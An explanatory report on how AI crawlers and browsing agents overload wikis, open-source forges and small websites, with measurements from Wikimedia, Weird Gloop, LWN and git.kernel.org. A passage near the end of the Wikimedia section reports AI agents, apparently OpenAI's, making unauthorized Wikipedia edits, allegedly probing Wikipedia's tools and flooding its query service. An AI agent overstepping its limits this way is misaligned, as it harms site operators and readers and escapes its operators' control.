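# AI web crawlers and agent traffic overloading third-party websites

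## How web crawling works and what changed in 2024

An AI web crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages, follows their links and collects their content for use in an AI system. Since 2024, people who run open-source projects, wikis, libraries and small websites have reported that these crawlers, together with AI assistants that open pages for their users, use so much server capacity that human readers get slow pages or error messages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, lists higher hosting costs, poorer performance and outages among the effects, and warns that some sites may eventually shut down. Operators mostly attribute the new traffic to AI companies, but they often can't confirm the source, because a server's log records the time of each request, the network address it came from and the name the visiting program gave for itself, which can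 be false.

### One page request

When a reader clicks on an old bug report on a small software project's website, the browser sends a few lines of text requesting the page. The request includes the page's address and a user-agent string, in which the program identifies itself by name and version. Many sites route requests through a content delivery network (CDN), a company's network of servers that keeps copies of a site's pages close to readers and can filter out unwanted visitors. If the CDN has a copy of the bug report, it returns that copy, and the project's own server doesn't have to handle the request.

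If the cache has no copy of the page, it passes the request to the project's server, which may have its own cache of pages it has already built. If that cache lacks the page too, the server runs a program that queries a database for the report and its comments and assembles the page from the results. Engineers call this a cache miss. It takes the server far more work than sending a stored copy, and Wikimedia has measured the difference on its own sites.

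A flood of cache misses can exhaust a site's bandwidth, processor time, database connections and staff time. Bandwidth is the amount of data the site's connection can carry, and hosting companies often bill for it. Processor time goes into building the pages. Database connections often run out first. A site's software keeps only a limited number of them open, and a slow query occupies one until it finishes. Once slow queries have taken them all, every other visitor who needs the database waits, even for a trivial page. A site can therefore go down while its processor and network connection still have spare capacity. Staff have to read the logs, write a filter and answer the readers it blocked by mistake.

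EFF's first two suggestions to site operators, which follow from this path, are to put a cache or a CDN in front of the site and to turn pages that depend on a database into static files. Both work well for human readers, most of whom want the same few pages, but crawlers request pages in a different pattern.

### How a crawler moves from link to link

In the basic loop described in lecture notes from UC Irvine, a crawler takes an address from a queue, fetches the page, analyses and stores it, adds its links to the queue, and repeats. It can start from a handful of pages. *Efficient crawling through URL ordering* (Cho, Garcia-Molina and Page, 1998) examines which addresses a crawler should visit first when it cannot cover the whole web, which was already a concern at the time.

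A crawler running the basic version of this loop ignores how popular a page is. It requests a bug report nobody has opened in nine years as readily as the front page, and the cache is unlikely to hold that report. Some sites also have no last page, such as a calendar with a "next month" link that goes on forever. A site that hosts program code may offer a comparison between any two versions of a file. A file with 1,000 versions has 499,500 such pairs, and each comparison has its own address and is built on request. Many ordinary sites contain endless structures of this sort by accident. Stanford University's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* classes them as "spider traps" and notes that software can generate them on the fly.

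Crawlers' speed also contributes to the problem. *Web Crawling* (Clifton, 2020) explains that a crawler spends most of its time waiting for responses, so its designers let it fetch hundreds of pages at once. Google designs its crawlers to run on thousands of machines simultaneously. Directing all that capacity at a single site would overload it. The usual remedy is a politeness policy, such as a pause between requests to the same server.

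Polite crawling is slow. At one request every ten seconds, a crawler fetches 8,640 pages a day, so a site with a million addresses would take almost four months, and by then many of the early pages would be out of date. On return visits, a crawler can avoid downloading unchanged pages again. It sends back a label (an "ETag") that the server attached to the page last time, and if nothing has changed, the server can reply with a few bytes instead of the whole page. Google's crawling system supports this method, though individual Google crawlers may not use it.

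### robots.txt

Crawlers have overloaded websites almost since they were invented. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known crawler to 1993, when an MIT student built one to measure the growth of the web. Within a year, crawlers had overwhelmed the site of Martijn Koster, a webmaster. He drew up the first version of robots.txt in response, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). The original standard, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), describes robots that "swamped servers with rapid-fire requests", fetched the same files repeatedly or wandered into "very deep virtual trees". Complaints in 2025 were much the same, apart from the scale.

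The remedy was a text file, placed at a fixed address on each site, that tells automated visitors what they may fetch. Robot authors and others agreed on it on a mailing list on 30 June 1994. Three days later, in an announcement also headed *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, Koster (1994) could write that most robots in operation already used it or had promised to. A short file might look like this:

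```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /compare/
Allow: /compare/help.html
Crawl-delay: 10
```

The first line applies the rules to every crawler that has no separate group in the file. In the second, the site asks those crawlers to stay out of all addresses that begin with /compare/, perhaps because the half-million file comparisons are there. The third makes an exception for one help page, which overrides the second line because the longest matching path takes precedence. In the last line, the site asks crawlers to wait ten seconds between requests.

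This remained an informal convention for 28 years. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. The standard covers the first three lines of the sample but omits crawl-delay, the only one of the four that limits the rate of requests. Crawlers may read extra lines, and practice differs. Anthropic supports what it calls the "non-standard Crawl-delay extension", while Google has stated in its documentation since October 2024 that such fields "aren't supported", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Clarified Support For Robots.txt Fields With Tiny Change* (2024). Kim and colleagues count crawl-delay among the common fields, but it is common only in relative terms. Search Engine Journal reports that, in web-wide data from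 2026, use drops off drastically after user-agent, allow and disallow.

If an overloaded server answers a request for robots.txt with a server error, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, which should in principle give the site some relief. If the file is merely missing, the crawler may access everything. A crawler may also use a stored copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a rule added during an overload can take a day to reach even a crawler that follows the rules.

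Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The 1994 text stated that nobody enforced it, and Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Gary Illyes of Google, a co-author of the standard, calls it an "honor system" in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a position paper for a 2024 workshop. For crawlers that do not behave, he adds, "we will always have firewalls". He writes that over four billion hosts use robots.txt and that the vast majority of crawler operators honour it. Controlled experiments have since found compliance to be less consistent than he describes.

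### The older bargain

The honour system lasted this long because both sides gained from it. A search engine copied a site's pages into its index and sent readers to the site in return. It also had reason to avoid overloading the site, because a search result that leads to a dead server is useless. Google still describes its goal as crawling as many pages as it can on each visit "without overwhelming your server", and it lets owners ask for a lower rate.

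In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the internet's long-term technical design, brought AI companies, publishers and engineers together to discuss whether the arrangement could carry over to AI. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises the discussion, in which one participant said "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". Participants saw search crawling as at least partly in the publishers' interest, but several pointed out that training an AI model gives a site no comparable return. Some thought AI hostile to publishers, because a reader who gets the answer from an assistant may never visit the page.

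That workshop was mostly about who may use content. Server load is a separate complaint, but the two have a common cause. A company that expects nothing more from a site has less to lose by overloading it. The number of companies had also grown. EFF describes many bots crawling for the same purpose at the same time, as if every AI company had to copy every website every day, and suggests that shared data suppliers could spare sites most of this traffic.

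### What AI systems fetch pages for

Crawling for training data drew attention first. Developers want as much text and as many images as they can get, so their crawlers visit many sites and fetch many pages from each. OpenAI uses GPTBot for this, and Anthropic uses ClaudeBot. Developers can also use a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, which saves the original sites from being crawled again. But some collections contain only links, such as the image dataset LAION-5B that Kim and colleagues mention, so everyone who wants the data has to download it again from the sites that host it.

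Indexing for AI search resembles traditional search crawling. OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot gather pages that an assistant can look up when it answers a question, and they have to revisit sites to keep that information current. As with traditional search, sites that want readers still have some reason to allow OpenAI's crawler, OAI-SearchBot. ChatGPT's search answers leave out sites that block it, though those sites can still appear as plain links.

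A user-triggered fetch happens when an assistant requests a page to answer someone's question. OpenAI makes these requests under the name ChatGPT-User, and warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a person started the action. Its documentation used to apply those rules to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Google's user-triggered fetchers also "generally ignore robots.txt rules", but sites can use the file to block Anthropic's equivalent, Claude-User. The argument for an exemption is that the program acts for one reader who wants one page, and browsers do not check robots.txt either. This argument is reasonable for a single request, but weaker if millions of people ask questions and each question opens several pages.

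Browsing agents are AI systems that open web pages as steps in a task, such as comparing prices or filling in a form. *FP-Agent* (2026) stresses that they use real browsers and do things people normally do, which makes them much harder than older bots to distinguish from people. A real browser usually also loads each page's images, scripts and style files, so one page view can cause dozens of requests. Some agents, including Google-Agent and Anthropic's Claude-Agent, identify themselves to websites.

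These categories are not always distinct in a server log. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl once and use the result for both purposes. A more serious problem is that the names identify only declared bots, which give their real names. OAI-SearchBot's user-agent string begins exactly like that of Chrome on a Mac and ends with the bot's name; without that ending, it would look like a person's browser. OpenAI publishes its crawlers' network addresses, so an operator can check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot is genuine. There is no such list for undeclared bots. They pose as ordinary browsers and may route their requests through residential proxies, services that make traffic appear to come from people's homes.

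The newest addition to robots.txt does little to reduce server load. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the IETF, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, that lets a site refuse AI training by all participating companies in one group of rules. Anthropic began to recognise the signal that day, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to do the same. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) points out that the draft has no official status but could become the de facto standard with the support of those four companies, and that it offers no matching choice for search. The more important limit for an overloaded server is that the signal governs what a company does with a page after fetching it and, as Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* notes, does not control crawling.

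### The episode in outline

Complaints from site operators were accumulating by the September 2024 workshop. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) recounts that the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. The best-known public accounts of overload appeared that March and April, including an angry essay by the software developer Drew DeVault and a report from the Wikimedia Foundation. In the same period, Cloudflare, a large CDN company, announced a maze of decoy pages for misbehaving bots. In July 2025, internet researchers met in Madrid for IRTF's *Special Session on AI Crawler Traffic Impacts* (2025), where Wikimedia, Cloudflare and the IETF's server staff described what they were seeing. The workshop report came out in May 2026, and the shared training signal followed at the end of October.

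## What Wikimedia and other wikis measured

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published the best-known measurement of the overload in April 2025. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that used the most computing resources. A minority of visitors can use most of a site's capacity because crawlers request pages that hardly any readers want, and those pages take the most work to produce.

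### Why crawlers miss the cache

Wikimedia builds its pages in two main data centres in the United States and keeps copies in five regional caching centres. If a caching centre has no copy of a requested page, it forwards the request to a main data centre and saves a copy of the page for the next reader.

A cached copy of a page saves work only if someone requests that page again. If 1,000 people each open one of the same ten articles, the servers build ten pages and the cache answers the other 990 requests. A crawler that requests 1,000 different pages, none of them in the cache, makes the servers build all 1,000. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, which Petrillo and Müller presented to internet researchers in Madrid in July 2025, reports that the cache answers most human requests, while bots' requests are more likely to reach a main data centre.

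This design works well even when readers rush to one article. When someone famous dies, editors keep changing the article, and each edit makes the stored copy out of date. The servers then have to rebuild the page, but each new copy serves many readers. Wikimedia Foundation's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, the notes of a 2025 hackathon session, mentions more than 30 million page views and edits when the basketball player Kobe Bryant died in 2020, and describes such spikes as manageable.

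Crawlers can also make the cache work less well for people. A cache has limited space, and many caches, including Cloudflare's, make room by discarding the pages that have gone longest without a request. A crawler that requests thousands of obscure pages fills the cache with them and pushes out pages that people do read. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, and Wildani and Ahmad illustrate it in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* with data from one machine in Cloudflare's network. The machine answered a clearly smaller share of requests from its cache when the requests included traffic from known AI crawlers, although Wildani and Ahmad call the impact "still relatively limited". The comparison would miss the effect of any crawlers that Cloudflare had failed to recognise.

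The same researchers are testing other rules for discarding cached pages. One of them, S3-FIFO, quickly drops a new page unless somebody asks for it again. Early experiments suggest that rules like this could restore the hit rate for human readers. The crawler's requests would still miss the cache, so the site's server would have to build those pages.

When someone at the hackathon asked about caching more aggressively, staff answered that they could only cache everything or nothing, because nobody can predict what a bot will request next. They thought caching everything was probably too expensive, though they had not worked out the cost. The databases hold about 500 gigabytes of article source text, and finished pages take up more. *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* (Mouzeli, 2025), a talk by a Wikimedia engineer speaking in a personal capacity, adds that caching everything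 would also involve storing petabytes of media and several variants of each page, and replacing copies after every edit.

### How 40,000 articles become a billion addresses

A cache stores each page under its address. Mouzeli explains that if two addresses differ in a single parameter after the question mark, the cache treats them as separate items, even when the server would return the same page for both.

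Wikis produce enormous numbers of such addresses. Weird Gloop, a company that hosts large video-game wikis, reported in its March 2026 post *Aggressive AI scrapers are making it kinda suck to run wikis* that its Old School RuneScape wiki has at least a billion reachable addresses, or at least 25,000 for each of its roughly 40,000 articles. Those articles contain nearly all the wiki's useful information.

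Most of the billion addresses are old revisions, comparisons between revisions, edit screens and maintenance lists. The number of comparisons grows fastest, as it does on code-hosting sites: an article with 225 saved versions has 25,200 possible pairs. If a wiki offers a list of its 40,000 articles in pages of 20, 50, 100, 250 or 500 entries, that list alone has 3,440 addresses.

People who don't edit the wiki rarely open any of these. According to Weird Gloop, most of the crawlers it sees seem to follow every link from the home page onwards, ignoring robots.txt and the sitemap that lists the worthwhile addresses. At one request every ten seconds, the polite rate in the earlier example, a crawler would need 317 years to fetch a billion addresses, and it would never finish because editors would keep adding new ones. It would also gain little from old revisions, since they mostly repeat text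 in the current article.

A page comparing two versions from an article's history is among the most demanding for a wiki's server to produce. The software has to load both versions, work out the differences and lay them out side by side. Weird Gloop reports that a cached page usually takes less than 20 milliseconds of processing, while one of these comparisons can often take one to two seconds, or 50 to 100 times as long.

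Suppose a wiki receives 900 requests from people for cached pages, which take 20 milliseconds of processor time each, and 100 requests from bots for comparisons of old page versions, which take 1.5 seconds each. The people's requests use 18 seconds in total and the bots' use 150, so the bots make 10% of the requests but use 89% of the processor time.

In real traffic, editors also open old revisions and bots fetch popular articles too. The table below allows for both, with the same 900 human and 100 bot requests and the same two processing times.

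| Assumption | People's processor time | Bots' processor time | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human requests cached, no bot requests cached | 18 s | 150 s | 89% |
| 2% of human requests also miss the cache | 45 s | 150 s | 77% |
| Half of bot requests are for cached pages | 18 s | 76 s | 81% |
| Both of these changes | 45 s | 76 s | 63% |

Even with both changes, a tenth of the requests uses well over half of the processor time. The results in the table also depend heavily on the human requests, because a 2% miss rate among those 900 requests more than doubles the processor time they use.

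### Wikimedia's figures

While migrating their systems, Wikimedia's engineers noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the main data centres came from programs that behaved like browsers and ran a page's JavaScript code after loading it. They looked more closely and estimated that bots made up at least 65% of this "expensive" traffic, meaning requests for content the cache had no copy of.

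Checking whether a visitor runs JavaScript is a useful but imperfect way to tell readers from bots, because some readers switch JavaScript off and some bots drive a real browser. Mueller and colleagues do not explain how the closer inspection dealt with either case.

Bots account for 65% of expensive requests, which miss the cache, and 35% of page views, a ratio of 1.86. People account for the other 35% of expensive requests and 65% of page views, a ratio of 0.54. Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that a page view by a bot was roughly 3.4 times as likely to be expensive as one by a person.

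This is only a rough number, partly because the two percentages may not cover the same traffic. One counts page views, while the other, according to Petrillo and Müller, covers bots "using all available access points", which would include the interfaces Wikimedia provides for programs (APIs). Mueller told readers of the republished article that the 65% was a sum across all projects, and that crawlers were also visiting the Foundation's bug tracker and code-review sites.

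The ratio is also sensitive to its inputs. The 65% is a minimum, and if the true share were 75%, the ratio would be 5.6. But the 35% may be too low. Heise's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* reports that Wikimedia improved its bot detection later in 2025 and found that much of an apparent rise in human visits that May and June had come from bots built to evade the older system. If bots had really made 45% of page views, the ratio would fall to 2.3. The ratio also doesn't measure how long each expensive page took to build.

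According to the same article, the bandwidth that Wikimedia used for multimedia downloads grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, another widely quoted number. Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's media library, holds 144 million images, videos and other files, which need no assembly but are large. Petrillo and Müller's slides give the 50% growth without the word "multimedia", which makes it sound broader than it was.

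Mueller and colleagues attribute most of the increase to programs that collect images for AI models. Staff at the hackathon said the increase came from web scraping, not the APIs. Neither account breaks the traffic down by sender or purpose, and one discussion group at the hackathon said user studies would be needed to understand what caused the 50% increase.

The effect of a higher baseline showed when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. People viewed his English Wikipedia article more than 2.8 million times in a day, which the site could manage. But many of them also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users, until engineers moved traffic to other routes.

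People caused that surge, but bots had already taken up some of the spare capacity. With made-up numbers, a connection that can carry 280 units has room for a surge of 150 on top of an ordinary load of 100, but not on top of 150. It is unclear whether the real connections would have coped at the 2024 baseline. Mueller and colleagues give no capacity figures, and since rerouting solved the problem, there was evidently room elsewhere in the network.

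A long-time Wikipedia editor, HaeB, responded that the Foundation was partly responsible for the image traffic. It has long offered Wikipedia's text as bulk downloads, but it had offered no public bulk download of Commons media for over a decade, so even a considerate developer had to fetch the files one by one. Wikimedia Finland had the same problem. A participant at the hackathon said that downloading all of Commons again, about a petabyte, would be another three-month project. Mueller replied that crawlers also take material already available in bulk, and that companies crawling the whole web probably prefer one tool that works on every site. That is a good reason to doubt that an image archive would have stopped them, but both explanations can be true. The Foundation has since tightened its rate limits, and it directs heavy commercial users to a paid service.

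### Short bursts at Weird Gloop

Wikimedia's percentages are averages, which seem to understate the problem. Weird Gloop's wikis, for example, receive about 250 million bot requests a month, or roughly 100 a second on average, but the requests often come in bursts of more than 1,000 a second. The company finds these bursts almost indistinguishable from a deliberate attack.

If every request were for an old comparison that takes 1.5 seconds to process, the average of 100 requests a second would keep 150 processor cores busy, and a burst of 1,000 a second would need 1,500. A site with 300 cores could easily handle the average, but in a burst it could finish only 200 of the 1,000 requests arriving each second. After ten seconds, 8,000 requests would be waiting, and the servers would need another 40 seconds to clear them. A reader who needed a freshly built page during that time might have to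 wait behind them.

Weird Gloop estimates that bots take about half of its processor time in the long run but cause about 95% of the slowness and outages that wikis suffer. A company can measure its own processor use, but the 95% figure appears to be a judgment, since Weird Gloop prefaces a similar figure, for server problems across all wikis that year, with "I'd guess".

The 50% figure also applies to traffic with Weird Gloop's countermeasures already in place. Without constant countermeasures, according to the post's estimate, bots would use about ten times as much computing power as everything else combined, or 91% of the total. That is close to the 89% in the worked example, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because nobody has published the mix of pages behind the estimate.

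Bots probably make up a minority of Weird Gloop's traffic too. Their 250 million requests a month come to a little over 8 million a day, while people view tens of millions of pages a day, according to the post. This comparison is loose because one page view can cause several requests. The pattern still resembles Wikimedia's, although Weird Gloop's figure is for processor time and Wikimedia's is for cache misses.

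### A two-processor server and a static archive

The Semantic Lab at Pratt Institute, a research group in New York, runs a much smaller site. It stores its research data in Wikibase, the software behind Wikimedia's database Wikidata, and offers the data for bulk download. By the end of September 2025, the site was receiving about a million requests a day on a server with two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. In *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase*, Miller (2025) reports timeouts, slowness and memory problems that built up over days until someone had to restart the machine.

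A million requests a day is fewer than 12 a second, but the server's two processors provide only 172,800 seconds of processing time a day, or 0.17 seconds per request. If the pages took as long as Weird Gloop's old comparisons, the server could build about 115,000 of them a day. Crawlers that blindly follow links in Wikibase reach such pages, because the links lead to endless revisions and comparisons of the same item.

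Miller saved about two weeks of logs before moving the site behind Cloudflare, which reduced the load. Only 15% of the requests came from bots that identified themselves. The rest appeared to come from ordinary browsers, at the equivalent of 700 to 900 visitors a minute, far more than a small research database could plausibly attract. More than half of all traffic came from Brazil, although the lab is American. The high request rate and the share of traffic from Brazil both make it very likely that most of these "browsers" were bots.

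OpenAI's GPTBot, the most active bot that identified itself, opened about 10,000 of the lab's items and used 7 gigabytes of bandwidth. Miller found that it generally navigated the site well, though only about 8% of its requests were for the structured data that the lab publishes for machines. Miller does not blame the bots that identified themselves for the breakdown, because an operator can easily block them by name.

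The Interactive Fiction Archive, a library of text-based games, ran smoothly under heavy bot traffic because, apart from a search box, it consists entirely of static files, many of them cached by Cloudflare. *AI web scrapers* (2025) counts 111,784 requests to it in 15 hours. Scrapy, a free crawling program, made 48,050 of them, GPTBot 16,211 and ClaudeBot 11,782. Excluding these, the other self-declared bots and the visitors that gave no name, 8,737 requests, or 8%, could have come from people.

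This fits the cache-miss explanation, but other differences between the two sites could also explain it. The archive received about two requests a second, against almost twelve at the Semantic Lab, and it already had a CDN in front of it. Most of the archive's bots also gave a name, while most of the lab's apparently hid their identity.

### What operators cannot tell from their logs

Site operators usually have to infer which visitors are bots. The Community Science Institute, which publishes water-quality data for New York State, estimates that 80–95% of its traffic comes from AI bots, according to *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025). It reasons that people all over the world have little use for regional water data, and that many visits come at mechanically regular intervals. These signs are persuasive evidence of automation but much weaker evidence of AI, because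 a price-comparison service or a badly written student project could produce the same pattern.

Weird Gloop's post calls the traffic "AI scrapers" throughout, but its author admits to having "no idea who's actually responsible for it". The author's suspects include data brokers, a leading AI company collecting data on the side, and hobbyists with access to residential proxies.

Network addresses don't establish who is behind a crawl. Heise notes that Brazil also stood out in the 2025 traffic that Wikimedia reclassified, but that doesn't mean the same people were behind both cases. When a crawler uses a residential proxy, the address belongs to a household with no part in the crawl. Weird Gloop receives unwanted requests from Google's and Facebook's own machines because outsiders misuse Google Translate and Facebook's link previews to fetch pages.

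Ordinary logs are also a poor measure of server load. Unless an operator has set the server to record processing time, a cached front page and a comparison that takes two seconds to generate each appear as one line. This is why Weird Gloop thinks headline numbers such as "8 million bot requests a day" seriously understate the problem.

Wikimedia announced on 5 October 2026 that it had traced millions of automated requests to AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the agents crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. Users of that service write their own database queries, so a stored answer is less likely to be reusable than a stored article.

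Wikimedia said the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May 2026, five months before the announcement. Tracing it took a dedicated investigation, and the Foundation complained about the effort. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* notes that nobody has confirmed the link to the outage.

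## Case reports from open-source projects and small sites

Wikimedia needed a dedicated investigation to trace one stream of traffic to its probable source, and smaller projects seldom have the staff for that. Their reports usually come from whoever was trying to keep the server running, and they tend to be more precise about the load than about who sent it.

### Read the Docs, July 2024

Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects and calls itself "generally bot friendly", objected to AI crawlers' behavior in the summer of 2024. Its post *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) describes several months of growing abuse, mainly from AI products and services, including bots that repeatedly downloaded large files. Willison (2024), in a blog entry with the same title, relayed the example that people still quote, in which one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped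 web pages in a month and cost Read the Docs over $5,000 in bandwidth.

That comes to about 7 cents per gigabyte. At this price, a reader who opens a two-megabyte page costs the site about a seventieth of a cent, so the crawler cost as much as about 36 million such page views. The crawling didn't require a big operation, because 73 terabytes spread over 30 days is about 225 megabits a second, which a good home fibre connection can carry.

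The damage to Read the Docs was the cost of bandwidth, and it had little to do with cache misses. Sending a zip file takes hardly any processor time because the file is already on disk. The administrator of a public archive described the opposite problem in a comment on an article at the technology site OSnews. The archive paid nothing extra for bandwidth but had too little computing power for all the searches bots were running, and dealing with them took most of a week.

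Read the Docs didn't name the crawler's owner, but some businesses could name theirs. *What just happened to TheNumbers.com should worry us all* (Follows, 2026) lists the repair-guide site iFixit, which logged a million hits from Anthropic's crawler in one day, and Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans. OpenAI's bot knocked Triplegangers offline during business hours, and its chief executive compared the episode to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a site to take it down. Few later complaints name a company so directly, because most of the bots involved pose as ordinary browsers.

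### LWN, February 2025

LWN, a Linux news site, has more than 750,000 articles, comments and other items, plus hundreds of thousands of archived emails. Like many sites, it had long limited how many requests one network address could make. Corbet (2025) explains in *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge* that this stopped working because scrapers' requests now came from "literally millions" of addresses all over the world, none of which made more than two or three requests in a week.

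A million addresses that each make three requests a week together send about five requests a second. That is enough to fetch every item on LWN four times a week, and no single address comes anywhere near a rate limit. Corbet, the site's editor, could still see that somebody was coordinating the requests because, unlike those from human readers, they followed a sorted list of pages in order and never came from the same address twice in the sequence.

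LWN's readers had to wait for pages when traffic spiked. The crawling continued, but LWN ended the delays, at least temporarily, by applying its limits to blocks of neighbouring addresses and fixing a couple of bottlenecks in its server configuration.

Corbet has strong evidence that the traffic is automated, but he infers the link to AI. He writes that the bots are "seemingly" collecting training data, and that he feels certain many companies are building models in secret, though he has "no specific examples to point to". He also predicted that the situation would get worse, and LWN went through an even heavier attack in January 2026.

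### Code-hosting sites, spring 2025

Several forges (sites where developers keep code and track bugs) reported trouble within a few weeks of each other. Like wikis, forges are vulnerable because they have vast numbers of pages that the server builds on request.

SourceHut's founder, Drew DeVault, whose essay made the problem widely known that March, reported spending 20% to 100% of his time in any given week dealing with AI crawlers. The site still had dozens of brief outages a week. For a small company, that staff time may well cost more than the bandwidth, although DeVault's range is too wide to support a cost estimate.

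Requests from network addresses belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba temporarily took down the forge of KDE, which develops a Linux desktop, according to Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026). This is better evidence of the source than most forges have, but the requests could have come either from Alibaba, which develops AI models, or from a customer renting its servers.

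OSnews reports that Fedora, a Linux distribution, had parts of its infrastructure down for weeks at a time. According to Pinggy, Fedora blocked all of Brazil from Pagure, its code-hosting site, after narrower measures failed. This presumably shut out Fedora's contributors in Brazil too.

Upgrading the server didn't always help. Purism, which makes Linux phones and laptops, moved its forge to a more powerful machine that spring, but a week later the site was still regularly going down for two to five minutes at a time.

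### Where the "97%" comes from

GNOME, another Linux desktop project, is the source of the claim that 97% of traffic comes from bots. Scrapers had caused "significant downtime" on its code-hosting site, according to the forum thread *Anime girl on Gnome GitLab*, so its administrators put the site behind Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser complete a small computation before a page loads.

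One of those administrators, Bart Piotrowski, then posted on Mastodon that the forge had received 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours and that only 3% had passed the challenge. Niccolò Venerandi of Libre News wrote that this was "hinting at" 97% bot traffic, and OSnews quoted Venerandi. Follows repeated the figure in 2026 without the hedge, writing that roughly 97% of GNOME's traffic "turned out to be bots".

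The sample covers one website for part of one day, and it counts failed challenges rather than bots. A reader who has switched off JavaScript or closes the tab while the computation is running also fails. One persistent bot can fail hundreds of times, while a bot that solves the challenge is counted among the 3%.

These errors have opposite effects, and the second can become very large. At git.kernel.org, a third of requests now get past Anubis, while the site's administrator thinks only about 2% of all requests are legitimate. By that estimate, treating the pass rate as the human share would overstate it about sixteenfold. GNOME's figure may well be close to correct for those two and a half hours, since few bots could solve the challenge in early 2025. But it can't be generalized to all open-source projects, let alone the web. GNOME has since decided to move its forge from Anubis to the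 bot-management service of Fastly, a CDN company.

### OpenWrt's wiki, April 2025

On 17 April 2025, a volunteer for OpenWrt, a free operating system for home routers, asked the other administrators for ideas after the project's wiki had been under heavy load for days. Jonglez (2025) reports in *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers* that the requests came from a huge number of household connections, mostly in Brazil. Some were labelled as coming from Windows 98 or Internet Explorer 6, which hardly anyone has used for years, so the labels were probably false.

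Jonglez was "pretty certain" that AI companies were paying the households to relay the requests. He cited a forum post in which someone described using residential proxies to collect training data. The post makes the practice plausible but doesn't connect any AI company to OpenWrt's wiki.

Other operators saw much the same pattern in their logs, with many home IP addresses making a few requests each, but explained it differently. Corbet thought the requests came from hacked computers that someone had bought access to on an underground market. The kernel.org administrator blames apps on phones and televisions that sell their owners' connections. No one can tell from the logs which of the three explanations is right.

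### git.kernel.org, August 2026

The most detailed figures come from git.kernel.org, where Linux developers keep their code. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who runs the site for the Linux Foundation, had long complained about crawlers. In February 2025 the site was getting bot traffic at "near-ddos levels", Ryabitsev (2025) told developers on the kernel mailing list. He moved the web pages to separate machines so that developers could still exchange code if bots took those machines down. Later he added Anubis.

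*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports that the site still receives about 6 million requests a day for commits, the individual changes that make up the code's history. A program called cgit turns each commit into a web page on request. The site has 90 processor cores across five locations, and 14 to 16 of them do nothing but produce these pages for scrapers.

By comparison, the servers use about 10 cores for git clones, which download a repository with its full history, and about 2.5 for legitimate browsing, according to Pinggy's account of Ryabitsev's chart. The scrapers therefore use more processor time than both combined.

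AI crawlers could have gotten the same commits with far less computation by cloning the main Linux repository. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports Ryabitsev's comparison of the two methods. One clone takes about 200 seconds of processor time, while fetching the repository's 1.48 million commits one page at a time takes 280 hours, or about 5,000 times as much.

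The site also holds 922 forks, copies of the repository in which developers make their own changes. The forks mostly contain the same commits, but each fork has a separate address for each commit. A crawler that fetched all these addresses would use 258,160 hours of processor time, which would take more than two years at 14 cores. That total excludes comparisons between commits, and the main repository alone has about 1.1 trillion possible pairs to compare.

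The processor figures are consistent. If a third of 6 million requests get through each day and keep 14 to 16 cores busy, each page takes 0.6 to 0.7 seconds. The 280 hours for 1.48 million commits come to 0.68 seconds per page. This agreement makes a gross error in the load figures unlikely, but it can't be counted as independent confirmation because both results may come from the same measurements.

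Ryabitsev's other figures fit less well. Some come from earlier posts on the kernel developers' social network, where he writes as Ryabitsev-Prime.

| | Earlier posts | August 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | About 7 million from bots, a "guesstimate" | About 6 million in all |
| Requests per minute | About 40,000 during a bad week | About 4,200 on average, from the daily figure |
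| Stopped before reaching the site | About 45% | 66% |
| Capacity spent on scrapers | 30%, or "one third" | 20%, though 14–16 of 90 cores is 16–18% |

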